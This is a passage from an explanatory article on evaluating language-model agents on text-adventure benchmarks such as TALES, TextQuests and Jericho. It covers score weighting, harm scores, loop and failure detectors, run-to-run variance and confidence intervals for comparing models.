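| TextWorld | 10 | 100.0 | 8.2 | 20.0 |
| TextWorldExpress | 16 | 96.8 | 12.7 | 19.4 |
| ALFWorld | 12 | 100.0 | 9.8 | 20.0 |
| ScienceWorld | 30 | 95.0 | 23.4 | 19.0 |
| Jericho | 54 | 22.2 | 9.8 | 4.4 |
| Total | 122 | – | 63.9 | 82.8 |

Both totals consist mostly of points from games that the best models have nearly solved. A model that earned nothing on Jericho and was perfect on the other four collections would score 55.7% with equal weight per task and 80% with equal weight per collection. Cui and colleagues compare their total to an exam in which the easier questions make up most of the marks and the rest take far more effort.

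The choice of weights also changes how the models rank. The table shows four models and their ranks among the configurations that played the whole suite.

| Model | Total, equal weight per task | Total, equal weight per collection | Jericho alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.9 (2nd) | 82.8 (2nd) | 22.2 (2nd) |
| o3 (medium effort) | 58.7 (8th) | 77.8 (10th) | 15.7 (11th) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.5 (12th) | 78.4 (8th) | 13.0 (joint 15th) |
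| GPT-5 | 57.5 (13th) | 75.6 (14th) | 17.2 (6th) |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 are tied on the published total. Sonnet 4.6 did better on TextWorldExpress (90.5% against 75.5%) and ALFWorld (100% against 93.3%), while GPT-5 was 4.2 points ahead on Jericho. Sonnet 4.6 leads by nearly three points if each collection has equal weight, and GPT-5 is well ahead if only the human-written games count.

Neither weighting is inherently correct. If every task counts equally, the total depends on how many games the designers included from each collection, so adding 30 ScienceWorld tasks would make science skills count for more. Weighting the collections equally makes one ALFWorld chore count as much as four and a half Jericho games. Equal weight per task seems better for strong models, because it gives more influence to the only collection that still separates them. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that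 the total depends on the mix of games and publish scores for all five collections, which are more useful than the total for choosing between Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.

### Should the score allow for the step limit?

o3's 13.3% on *Zork I* after 100 steps looks less dismal next to the walkthrough's 29.1%. It is tempting to divide one by the other and report that o3 earned 45.7% of what a player who knows the solution would have earned in the same time.

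TALES doesn't divide an agent's score by the walkthrough's score at the same step, partly because Cui and colleagues want scores to stay comparable when the step limit changes. The walkthrough reaches 100% well before step 1,000, so dividing by its score would show o3 falling from 45.7% to 20.9% in its 1,000-step run, even though o3 had earned more points.

The other reason is that a walkthrough's score at a given step is only a lower bound on what a player could have earned by then. Walkthrough writers aim to finish the game and may leave easy points until later. Claude Opus 5 averaged 32.2% on *Zork I* after 100 steps, more than the walkthrough, so its adjusted score would be 111%. At 50 steps, the evaluator would have to divide by zero in the four Jericho games where the walkthrough has no points yet.

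The walkthrough is still a useful reference, and TALES prints its score underneath the models' scores. Readers can then see that a model with 22% has a lot of room to improve, but less than the full gap to 100%.

### Cost and harm

None of these measures accounts for how much text a model writes or how much it costs to run. In TextQuests without clues, o3 made about 8 points more progress than GPT-4.1 but wrote about 14 times as much text. In the four-game comparison by Entropic Thoughts, Claude 4 Opus was about 5 percentage points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a gap too small to be statistically reliable with four games, but its output cost over 100 times as much per token. The value of a few extra points depends on the use, so it makes more sense to report cost next to the score than to combine them into one number.

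TextQuests also measures harm, using earlier annotations in which researchers marked actions in these games that are harmful to some degree. A game's harm score is the sum of the degrees of harm of the player's actions, and the suite reports the average over the games.

The harm score is a sum, so it grows with the length of the run. GPT-5's score without clues was 17.2 after 500 steps and 26.2 after 800, about 0.03 per step in both cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 15.9 to 39.8, so it did harm at about two and a half times its earlier rate in the last 300 steps. Phan and colleagues recommend dividing by the number of steps when runs differ in length. A low score can also reflect a lack of progress. Llama 4 Scout had the lowest harm score without clues, 7.4, but it also made the least progress, 4.8%, and a player that hardly gets anywhere has few chances to do harm.

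## Detecting loops and other failures

Two agents can each finish a 100-step run of *Zork I* with 40 points, even though one is still finding new rooms at step 100 and the other has wandered through the same few places since reaching 40 points at step 70. The scores in the last section don't show this difference, so an evaluator who wants to know what went wrong has to check the record of commands and observations. Thousands of runs are too many to read, so researchers write programs that search the records for signs of failure. The easiest sign to search for is a loop, a stretch of play in which the agent repeats commands and nothing new results.

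### What loops look like

| Length of the loop | Commands, with the observations in brackets |
|---|---|
| One command | pray (If you pray enough, your prayers may be answered.), pray (the same), pray (the same) … |
| Two rooms | west (Living Room), east (Kitchen), west (Living Room), east (Kitchen) … |
| Four rooms | south (South of House), east (Behind House), north (North of House), west (West of House), south (South of House) … |

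The praying excerpt comes from a run of *Zork I* by Claude 3.5 Haiku that Cui and colleagues describe. The model typed "pray" for 36 steps, more than a third of the run. The game's reply encourages more prayer rather than reporting an error. Prayer works only at the altar in the underground temple, where once is enough. The other two excerpts are illustrations set in real *Zork I* rooms.

In *Using reinforcement learning to learn how to play text-based games*, Zelinka (2018) explained such loops by representing a game as a graph, with a point for each state and an arrow for each command. Most text adventures contain cycles, since two connected rooms are enough to make one. A player with no memory that always responds to the same text in the same way can never leave a cycle once it has completed one. For example, if it answers the kitchen's description with "west" and the living room's with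 "east", it will move between the two rooms forever.

Language models can get stuck in loops even when they see the whole record of play, which grows with every trip around the cycle and so gives them the information they need to escape. Phan and colleagues observed that, as the record in TextQuests grew, models got stuck walking in circles and became more likely to repeat old commands than to form new plans. One possible reason is that language models are trained to continue text, so a repetitive record may lead them to repeat more.

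### Building a detector

The simplest check counts a step as wasted if the player repeats the previous command and gets the same error message again. It needs a list of each game's error messages, and it would miss repeated praying because the reply isn't an error.

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, used a broader definition for agents that call software tools. Let *a*ₜ be the command at step *t* and *o*ₜ the observation that follows. Their detector builds a signature

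*x*ₜ = (*κ*(*a*ₜ), *o*ₜ),

where *κ* removes differences in formatting, such as extra spaces. Step *t* is a repeat if *x*ₜ = *x*ᵢ for some earlier step *i*, and a run loops if it contains at least one repeat. Both parts of the signature have to match, so a repeated command that brings back new text doesn't count. On the praying run, this check would flag every prayer after the first.

A check for cycles looks for a block of steps that repeats immediately. For a block of length *L*, it tests whether the last *L* signatures match, in order, the *L* before them. It must try several values of *L*, because the evaluator doesn't know in advance how long a cycle will be.

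The last check uses the game's hidden state, which in TextWorld is the list of facts that make up the world. According to *EMemBench* (2026), a test of agents' memory, Jericho gives access to some of the same information for the human-written games. The check flags a step if both the resulting state and the observation have occurred before, because the player has then neither changed nor learned anything.

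This example applies all four checks to an invented game. The player starts in a yard with a locked shed. A gardener is digging in the garden to the north. After the player has waited there three times, the gardener goes home and leaves the key behind. Each letter stands for a different state of the game, and A is the starting state.

| Step | Command | Observation | State | Same error | Seen before | Cycle | Nothing new |
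|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open shed | The shed is locked. | A | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | open shed | The shed is locked. | A | Flag | Flag | – | Flag |
| 3 | open shed door | The shed is locked. | A | – | – | – | Flag |
| 4 | north | Garden. A gardener is digging. | B | – | – | – | – |
| 5 | south | Yard. There is a shed here. | A | – | – | – | Flag |
| 6 | north | Garden. A gardener is digging. | B | – | Flag | – | Flag |
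| 7 | south | Yard. There is a shed here. | A | – | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| 8 | north | Garden. A gardener is digging. | B | – | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| 9 | wait | Time passes. | C | – | – | – | – |
| 10 | wait | Time passes. | D | – | Flag | – | – |

At step 7, the cycle check (with *L* = 2) detects that the player has entered "north, south" twice in a row. DeLoop's check flags the walking one step sooner, but it also flags the second "wait", even though that wait brings the player closer to the key. The hidden-state check doesn't flag the waits, because each one changes the gardener's count. It does flag step 3, where the player reworded a command that had already failed, and step 5, where the player walked back to a yard it had already seen.

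That result depends on which parts of the hidden state the check compares. If it used only Jericho's object tree, which records where things are, it would miss the gardener's count and wrongly flag step 10. If it compared the game's entire memory, including a move counter, no state would ever repeat and it would flag nothing. In *Zork I*, the thief moves around and the lantern battery runs down while the player walks in circles, so an evaluator has to decide which changes to ignore. The battery is a hard case because a player pacing between two lit rooms with the lantern on makes no progress but uses up battery power it will need later.

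Simpler rules fail in more predictable ways. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general guide to building agents, suggests flagging any action that occurs twice within a set number of steps. This rule ignores the observations, so it would flag a player who types "north" three times and reaches three new rooms. The guide also suggests checking whether the state has stayed the same for several steps. That would catch the attempts on the shed but not the walk between yard and garden, where the state changes at every step and then changes back. A better check is whether the player has reached any state it hasn't been in before.

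### False alarms and misses

Repetition is often the right way to play. In *Zork I*, a player who has opened the dam has to wait for the reservoir to drain. In a fight with the troll, the player types the same attack repeatedly. The game has a limited number of messages for a missed blow, so it can repeat the same text while the troll's condition gets worse. A player returning treasures to the trophy case walks the same route many times, and DeLoop's check flags the later trips even though the player is carrying something different each time.

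The restore feature in TextQuests creates a similar problem for the hidden-state check. A player that restores an earlier save returns by design to a state that has already occurred, but it may have learned something important in between.

The opposite error is to miss a real loop. A check that compares exact wording doesn't count "open shed", "open shed door" and "pull shed open" as repeats. Changes in the game's text can also hide a loop. *Zork I* prints the full description of most rooms only on the first visit, so the second visit produces different text and DeLoop's check doesn't count it as a repeat. The game also answers "jump" with one of several jokes, so DeLoop's check would miss a repeated "jump" each time a new joke appeared.

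Requiring more repetition can reduce false alarms. According to Chen and colleagues, OpenHands, a platform for software-writing agents, raises an alarm only after four consecutive steps with identical actions and identical results. That rule would flag nothing in the invented run. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026), a study of small models that operate a computer through its screen, instead uses a simple rule to pick out suspicious repetition and then has the model itself confirm or reject the alarm. This takes little compute because the model judges only the suspicious steps, but it relies on the judgment of a model that may be stuck.

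### The two detectors in TALES

Cui and colleagues wrote two detectors and applied them to the TALES runs. The one for what they call rule-learning failures goes through each transcript twice, first counting commands that the player keeps repeating despite repeated errors from the game, then counting steps in which the player has settled into a word-for-word cycle. It requires exact matches so that it doesn't count it as a failure when a player rewords a command until the parser accepts it. It would ignore step 3 of the invented run, and whether that is a miss depends on whether rewording should count as a failure.

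The other detector looks for commands that refer to things that are not there, which Cui and colleagues call situated-awareness failures. It replays the player's commands in the game and reads the true location of every object from the hidden state. It then sorts the failures into three groups:

| Failure | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The object exists nowhere in the game, and no observation has mentioned it | Taking a crowbar in a game that has none |
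| Stale reference | An observation mentioned the object, but it no longer exists | Reading a leaflet after burning it |
| Scope violation | The object is in a place the player has visited, but the player has left and isn't carrying it | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a ScienceWorld kitchen, tried to take a red wire it had seen in the workshop |

A player who types "take lantern" in the forest at the start of *Zork I* makes a mistake that fits none of these three groups. The lantern exists, but it is in a room the player hasn't visited, and no observation has mentioned it. A model that remembers *Zork I* from its training data could make this mistake.

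The detector also counts only commands, so it misses a false belief until that belief leads to a failed command. Phan and colleagues describe models that dropped a matchbook in the Atlantis Room in *Zork I* and later believed they had left it in the Studio. Walking to the Studio would look like ordinary travel, and only an attempt to pick up the matchbook there would count as a failure.

TALES has no detector for poor strategy. Cui and colleagues argue that a player in an unfamiliar game has to spend steps finding out what is possible, and an observer can't tell this apart from wasting them. Whether a step was wasteful depends on what the player already knew, and part of that comes from training data that nobody can inspect. One of their hand-labelled examples shows how hard this is to judge. In a ScienceWorld task to freeze lead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet opened the kitchen freezer while looking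 for the lead. They marked this as a failure because nobody keeps lead in a freezer, but a player who has to freeze something also has a reason to look at the freezer.

### What the failure counts show

The ten best models in TALES averaged between 4.4 and 9.5 failures per game, counting both detectors, while the median over all 76 configurations was 32. Cui and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.87 between worse score rank and more failures. A value of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

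Part of this agreement comes from the length of the runs. A model that cooks its meal and wins in 15 steps has 15 chances to fail, while a model that never finishes has 100. Strong models finish most of the easier games early, which partly explains their low failure counts. On Jericho, where models rarely finish, the same ten models averaged between 7.7 and 11.6 failures in 100 steps, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 7.1 and 8.2. Those differences are much smaller than the gap between 7 and 32. Dividing failures by the number of steps would remove the advantage of short runs.

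Eleven configurations averaged more than 100 failures per game although no run lasted more than 100 steps, so one command can evidently count more than once. The general pattern also has large exceptions. Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's o3 at low reasoning effort had similar failure counts, 11.6 and 12.0 per game, but their total scores were 15.5% and 54.8%. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, had 132.6 failures per game and still scored 35.1%. A low count is not evidence of good play, because a model can avoid repeating itself without making progress.

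Earlier, Cui and colleagues had labelled failures by hand in 28 runs, in which four Claude configurations each played seven difficult games. The most common type was failure to learn from feedback, which accounted for 25.3 of the 39.1 failures Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged per game. Every repeated step counted separately, so if the praying run was one of Haiku's seven, it added about five to Haiku's average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about half as many errors with reasoning (5.7) as without (10.9), but reasoning hardly changed its total score on TALES.

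Reasoning made little difference to whether a model fell into a cycle at all. On Jericho, a cycle occurred in 52.4% of the runs by models that didn't reason before acting and in 51.2% of the runs by models that did. With 1,350 runs in each group, that is a difference of about 16 runs. The two groups differed much more near the end of the run:

| Jericho, 100 steps | Models without reasoning | Models with reasoning |
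|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one cycle | 52.4% | 51.2% |
| Runs that gained points in the last 25 steps | 19.5% | 33.6% |
| Novelty of observations in the last quarter | 37.9% | 52.8% |
| First-time commands that led to a new state without a parser error | 65.8% | 76.5% |

The share of runs with a cycle doesn't show how long the cycles lasted, since two trips between rooms count as much as 36 prayers. The table may mean that both groups got into loops equally often but the reasoning models got out sooner. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which didn't reason first, had 40 points in *Zork I* by step 71 and spent its last 30 steps in places it had already visited, trying things that had already failed.

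It is less clear that reasoning caused the difference. The reasoning group contained newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, while the other group included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played both with and without reasoning, and reasoning didn't raise its Jericho score.

### Do loops cause failure?

Chen and colleagues tested this question more directly than anyone has in text adventures, mostly using CodeGym, a set of coding problems that an agent solves by calling tools. Across six models from the Qwen3 and Gemini families, 59.5% of the runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of the runs without one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48% and 12%. However, harder problems lead to longer runs, which have more chances to contain a repeat, so a gap would exist even if loops did no harm.

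A better test is to remove the loops and see whether success improves. Chen and colleagues took each repeated action from a model's own runs and paired it with the next action in the same run that was different and not itself a repeat. They then trained the model to prefer the later action. For Qwen3-8B, this cut the share of runs with a loop from 57.3% to 6.1%, but success rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. This small model looped mostly because it couldn't find the right action. Success rose by about 7 percentage points for each of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, so loops had probably kept them from solutions they could have found.

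Some of the improvement in the loop rate came from stopping sooner. At points where Qwen3-8B had previously looped, Chen and colleagues found that the trained version ended the task 24.0% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the untrained version. In a text adventure, where the player usually loses nothing by continuing, giving up would avoid some loops but could also mean missing points.

The results on text-based games were also mixed. After Qwen3-8B was trained on loops from several environments, the share of its ALFWorld runs that contained loops fell from 55.2% to 27.6%, but its success rate rose only from 37.3% to 38.1%. In ScienceWorld, loops fell from 96.5% to 83.5% of runs, and success fell from 3.5% to 1.5%. Qwen3-32B, trained only on CodeGym loops, improved its ALFWorld success rate more, from 33.6% to 42.5%.

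Chen and colleagues also took 300 points in the middle of Qwen3-8B's runs and deleted the record of the last completed action. The model then repeated that action 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was there. A harness that summarises the record can therefore cause loops that an evaluator would blame on the model. With the full record, Qwen3-8B still looped in 29.0% of its runs, which is a fairer measure of the model's own tendency to loop.

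### Naming the failure

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *BenchTrace*, tried to detect a wider range of failures, including the strategic ones that TALES leaves out. They collected 1,821 runs on six kinds of task, 242 of them on Jericho games. Their rules for Jericho include these:

| Failure | Rule |
|---|---|
| Loop | The player repeats the same command in the same room during a stretch without progress |
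| Feedback blindness | The player repeats a command after the game has rejected it |
| Inefficient route | The player takes more than twice as many steps between two milestones as the walkthrough |
| Unexplored direction | The game mentions an exit, and the player never tries it on several visits |
| Perception error | The player reaches the right room for a milestone but never tries the right command |
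| Decision error | The player tries the right command at the wrong time, or on the wrong object |

The loop rule compares rooms, while DeLoop compares observations, so the rule still works when a room's description changes between visits. Its progress condition keeps it from flagging a player who repeats a route while earning points, but it can still flag one who is waiting for the reservoir to drain.

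The rule for inefficient routes avoids Cui and colleagues' objection by using the walkthrough as a standard. This gives a clear answer, but the standard is severe because a first-time player has to explore. A player who looks into three side rooms on the way to a milestone can easily take twice as many steps as someone who knows the solution. These rules are more useful for finding steps worth checking than for measuring how well a player explores.

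Even with written rules, annotators disagree about the type of failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash independently labelled every run. Their labels for the type of failure in Jericho games had a Cohen's kappa of 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed more about where the failure occurred. A human expert resolved the disagreements over the most important failures. Other models then chose the type of failure from the list after being told which steps to examine. On Jericho, GPT-4.1 matched the final label 43.8% of the time and Qwen3-32B 40.4%. Stronger models may do better, but evaluators who use a model to classify failures should first check a sample by hand.

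Huang and colleagues also measured whether agents avoid a known failure. They cut a run just before the failure happened, let an agent continue from there, and checked whether it made the same mistake. Without lessons from earlier runs, Qwen3-32B avoided the failure in 30.1% of the Jericho cases and GPT-4.1 in 31.3%. However, Qwen3-32B repeated the failure 3.3 times on average and GPT-4.1 only 1.7 times. As with the cycles in TALES, counting repeats reveals differences between players that don't show up in a yes-or-no measure. The check for avoidance is imperfect, and for strategic failures such as loops it agreed with a reference set of human and model judgements 74.2% of the time.

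### Early signs that more steps will help

Longer runs are expensive, and most older models gained little from them, so it would be useful to know from a model's first 100 steps whether a longer run is worthwhile. Cui and colleagues looked for early signs of this in seven models that played with limits of both 100 and 300 steps: Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano. They measured each model's behaviour mostly on the easier collections and compared it with the model's gain on Jericho between steps 100 and 300.

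| Sign in the first 100 steps | Spearman correlation with the later gain | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Observations in steps 71–100 are still as varied as in steps 1–30 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Runs stall for at least 15 steps after step 25, then improve | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Runs reach their best score late | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Average points gained in steps 76–100 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Share of runs with any gain in steps 76–100 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
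| Acting on things that are not there | −0.39 | – |
| Repeating failed commands or cycles | −0.82 | – |

The signs of the correlations make sense together. A model that still produces new observations near step 100 is exploring, so it can find more with more steps. A model that repeats itself will mostly keep doing so. Referring to a missing object uses up a step or two and has little bearing on the next 200, which fits its weak correlation.

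The figures look more certain than they are. Spearman's coefficient for *n* models is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. With seven models, this is 1 − Σ*d*² ÷ 56. A coefficient of 0.93 means that Σ*d*² is 4, for example because two pairs of neighbouring models changed places. A few more changes would lower it a lot. By chance alone, seven models would produce a coefficient beyond 0.79 or −0.79 about one time in twenty, and the two signs at 0.75 fall short of that. Cui and colleagues also report the strongest of the signs they tried, which makes a lucky result more likely, and each model played only once.

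The choice of models is another problem. Four of the seven are large and three are small versions. If the large ones all gained more than the small ones, a sign that only told large from small, and ordered the models at random within each group, would have an average correlation of 0.75. Most of the correlations could therefore come from the difference between large and small models, which an evaluator knows without any test. The top two signs probably add some information beyond model size, but confirming this would take more models of similar strength.

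The newest models also give reason for caution about failure counts. In its first 100 steps on Jericho, Claude Opus 5.5 had 8.2 failures per game, which was within the range of the older models. It then gained 37 points by step 500, an increase that its early failure count did little to predict.

### Counting, stopping and warning

Once a detector finds a loop, the evaluator can record it and let the run continue, end the run, or tell the agent.

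Recording doesn't affect play, so the score still describes the model in the plain harness. The evaluator can also revise the detector later and rerun it on the old transcripts, but must pay for the wasted steps. At o3-pro's price in Affine Layer's test, 36 prayers would have cost about $8.

Stopping the run saves that money, but it may lower the best score and can't raise it. Affine Layer's rule of ten identical commands in a row is fairly safe, although a player waiting for something slow could trigger it. Stricter rules would lose more points, because models do recover. A third of the reasoning models' Jericho runs gained points in the last 25 steps, and Cui and colleagues attribute GPT-6 Astra's lead to its ability to get back on course after a setback. A rule that ends runs at the first sign of a loop would hide this ability. An evaluator can estimate the loss beforehand by applying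 the rule to finished runs and adding up the points scored after it would have stopped them.

Warning an agent that it is stuck changes the test, because a long game partly measures whether the player notices this on its own. A prompt can also give help in advance. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which presents a method for agents that learn from earlier runs, uses a Jericho prompt with an instruction not to repeat failed actions or walk north, south and north again. A low loop rate under that prompt doesn't show how the model would behave without it.

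Warnings have done little to help small models. Lee and Choi gave a screen-operating agent built on Qwen3-VL-30B a written warning whenever it was looping. The agent repeated the same action 61.5% of the time, and 92.8% of the warned runs still failed. Chen and colleagues used a harness that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result instead. Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the refusals, and its success rate stayed at about 25%. Asking the model to reflect on its mistakes when it got stuck didn't help either.

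Lee and Choi had more success when the harness made the change for the agent. When it detected a loop, the harness asked the model for four more candidate actions, removed those that matched the loop, and had the model choose among the rest. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, which used only this part of their method, success on a set of 361 computer tasks rose from 32.8% to 34.8%, with a standard deviation of about one point between trials. This would be easy to apply to text adventures, where the harness could remove "pray" from the options after the fourth prayer. The score would then measure the model and the harness together, so the evaluator would also need a score without this intervention to see what it added.

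## Repeating runs and comparing models

Lee and Choi's gain of two percentage points is believable partly because the success rate varied by only about one point between trials. Scores on text adventures often vary much more. In Entropic Thoughts' *Haiku 4.5 Playing Text Adventures* (2025), Claude Haiku 4.5 beat every earlier model by a wide margin on its first run. The writer found this suspicious and ran it again, and the lead disappeared. After three runs per game, Haiku 4.5 did about as well as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which costs half as much.

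### Why the same model gets different scores

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software running it draws one at random. The same model can therefore respond to the same observation with "north" in one run and "open mailbox" in another. Some games also have random events, such as the fights in *Zork I*.

Small differences then grow, because each command changes both the game and the record the model reads at the next step. One early accident, such as a lost fight or a pepper fried by mistake, can affect the final score more than all the choices that follow it.

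### What fixed seeds and zero temperature remove

A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Cui and colleagues gave the agent a different fixed seed in each of their five runs but kept each game's default seed. With the same game seed, identical commands should lead to identical fights. But one extra command can shift the sequence, so a player who looks around before attacking a troll may get a different result. Because all five runs start from the same sequence of chance events, fresh game seeds would probably produce more variation.

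Temperature controls how randomly the software draws the next token. At zero it always takes the most probable one, so the same prompt should always get the same reply. The AI company Thinking Machines tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) by sending one request to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

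The variation comes from rounding. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but if it does the subtraction first it gets 0.1. The order of such additions inside a model depends on how many requests the server processes together, which changes with the number of users. When Thinking Machines removed this dependence, all 1,000 replies were the same. The fix slowed the server considerably, and someone testing a commercial model over the internet can't apply it. Sending a fixed seed doesn't solve the problem either. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reports that its provider's replies still varied.

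Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times each on 500 programming tasks. Scores varied between runs at least as much at temperature zero as at the usual settings. In one pair of runs at zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. Temperature zero can also change how well an agent performs. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

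Some models in TALES seem to have repeated themselves almost exactly. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a standard deviation of 0.0 on TextWorld and on Jericho, which suggests that its five runs were nearly identical. Its surprisingly low 35.5% on TextWorld may therefore reflect only one distinct playthrough of each game. A deviation of zero shows that the result is repeatable under these exact settings, but not how the model would score after a trivial change to the prompt.

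### Six runs on seven games

In 2025 Entropic Thoughts ran Gemini 2.5 Flash six times on each of seven games and scored each run by the achievements it earned within a step limit. The table gives these scores as percentages. The last column shows how much scores varied between models when each played the game once. It is calculated from the same article's results, which cover 17 models on the first four games and five of the better models on the last three.

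| Game | Six runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average | Standard deviation, same model | Standard deviation, different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *9:05* | 73, 86, 86, 80, 53, 60 | 73 | 14 | 24 |
| *Lockout* | 30, 46, 46, 38, 23, 23 | 34 | 11 | 6 |
| *Dreamhold* | 53, 40, 46, 46, 53, 26 | 44 | 10 | 15 |
| *Lost Pig* | 46, 40, 40, 40, 46, 40 | 42 | 3 | 9 |
| *For a Change* | 16, 11, 16, 5, 0, 11 | 10 | 6 | 13 |
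| *Plundered Hearts* | 19, 19, 19, 23, 28, 28 | 23 | 4 | 6 |
| *So Far* | 14, 57, 71, 71, 71, 0 | 47 | 32 | 13 |

On *So Far*, one model's scores ranged from 0 to 71% across runs, while five models scored between 0 and 28%. A single run of that game is almost no evidence of which model is better. Entropic Thoughts concluded that including the game was a mistake, and that another run of a game with a more linear opening, such as *Lost Pig*, would be more informative.

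A noisy game can still be useful if models' scores on it differ widely. Scores on *9:05* vary far more between runs than those on *Lost Pig*, but they also differ far more between models. Steady scores may only mean that models consistently fail to make progress. Entropic Thoughts gave this explanation for the steady scores on *For a Change* and *Plundered Hearts* in the later test with Haiku 4.5. Entropic Thoughts' *Updated LLM Benchmark (Gemini 3 Flash)* (2025) dropped both games along with *So Far*.

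The average of such runs is a safer summary than the best one, which on *So Far* was 71% against an average of 47%.

### How precise is a five-run average?

The standard deviation, *σ*, describes how much single runs vary. The standard error describes how much an average of *n* runs would vary if somebody repeated the whole test, and it is *σ* ÷ √*n*. For a game like *9:05*, with a deviation of 14 points, five runs give

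14 ÷ √5 = 6.3 points.

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean, here about 12 points. That is too narrow, because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Student's *t* distribution corrects for this by replacing 1.96 with 2.78, which gives about 17 points. If the model averaged 73%, its long-run average could plausibly lie anywhere from 56% to 90%.

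The difference between two models' mean scores is uncertain because both means are. If each model has five runs with a standard deviation of 14 points, each mean has a standard error of 6.3 points, and the difference has a standard error of √(6.3² + 6.3²) = 8.9 points. The difference then has to reach about 20 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

### Did the action tool help Claude Opus 4.6?

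The action-tool check described earlier is a real case. Over five runs each way, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16.2 ± 1.2 on Jericho with plain text and 17.8 ± 1.8 with the tool. The figure after the ± is the standard deviation of the five run averages, so each has to be divided by √5 first:

1. The standard errors are 1.2 ÷ √5 = 0.54 and 1.8 ÷ √5 = 0.80.
2. The standard error of the difference is √(0.54² + 0.80²) = 0.97.
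3. The difference, 1.6, is 1.6 ÷ 0.97 = 1.65 standard errors.
4. With this few runs, it would need to be about 2.4 standard errors to pass the usual 5% test.

If the tool had no effect, a gap this large would appear about one time in seven. The 95% interval for the effect runs from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 3.9.

Misreading the ± figures as standard errors would put the difference between the models at 0.7 standard errors instead of 1.65, making the evidence look weaker than it is. Papers should specify what their ± figures represent. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests how agents learn in unfamiliar games, does this.

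### Why 54 games are steadier than one

Lucky runs on some games tend to cancel unlucky ones on others. If *G* games vary independently with deviations *σ*₁ to *σ*_G, the average of one run on each has a standard deviation of

√(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² + … + *σ*_G²) ÷ *G*.

If all 54 Jericho games were as variable as *9:05* was for Gemini, this would be 14 ÷ √54 = 1.9 points.

Variation between runs cancels less well across the suite when a few games cause most of it. With the action tool, Opus 4.6 had an average deviation of 4.8 points per game. If every game varied equally, the suite average would have a deviation of 0.7, but the measured figure was 1.8. All-or-nothing games probably explain much of the difference. A model that finishes the one-point version of *9:05* in two runs out of five has a deviation of about 50 points on that game, which alone gives the 54-game average a deviation of nearly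 one point.

On TALES at 100 steps, GPT-6 Astra's 4.9-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 is about five standard errors if both vary as much as Opus 4.6 did. Its 2.1-point lead over Claude Fable 5, which played only once, is about 1.3 standard errors, so the order of those two is still uncertain.

### Adjusting for difficulty with few games

In the Haiku 4.5 test, Entropic Thoughts' regression on game difficulty gave *Plundered Hearts* a coefficient of −0.45 relative to *9:05*, so 35% on *Plundered Hearts* counted the same as 80% on *9:05*.

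With few games, the adjustment leaves too much noise. In the first test, 17 models played four games once each, and refitting the regression to those results leaves about 12 points of unexplained variation in each score. The standard error of the difference between two models is then 12 × √(2 ÷ 4) = 8.5 points, so a model has to be about 17 points from the baseline to stand out. Only four of the other 16 models were that far away, all of them below it: Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Mistral Small 3. Claude 4 Opus came first, but its lead of about 9 points was too small to stand out.

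The regression also assumes that a hard game lowers every model's score by the same amount. But GPT-5 Chat scored 44% on *For a Change* and 0% on *So Far*, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored 11% and 28%, so no single difficulty value per game fits both models. Such reversals tend to average out over dozens of games, but they can change the ranking when there are only four.

*GLM 5.2 Playing Text Adventures* (2026), by the same writer, tested fewer models with more runs each. GLM 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each made 17 attempts across five games, with the same spending limit. GLM earned 15% fewer achievements, a statistically significant difference. The regression treated game difficulty as a random effect, which assumes the five games came from a wider population of easier and harder ones. But it also assumed the same gap between the models on every game, so the result is good evidence about these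 five games and weaker evidence about others.

### Prompts tuned on one model

Evaluators usually improve a prompt by watching a model play and adding a sentence whenever it makes a silly mistake. These additions address that model's faults, so other models get advice they may not need and lack advice that would help them.

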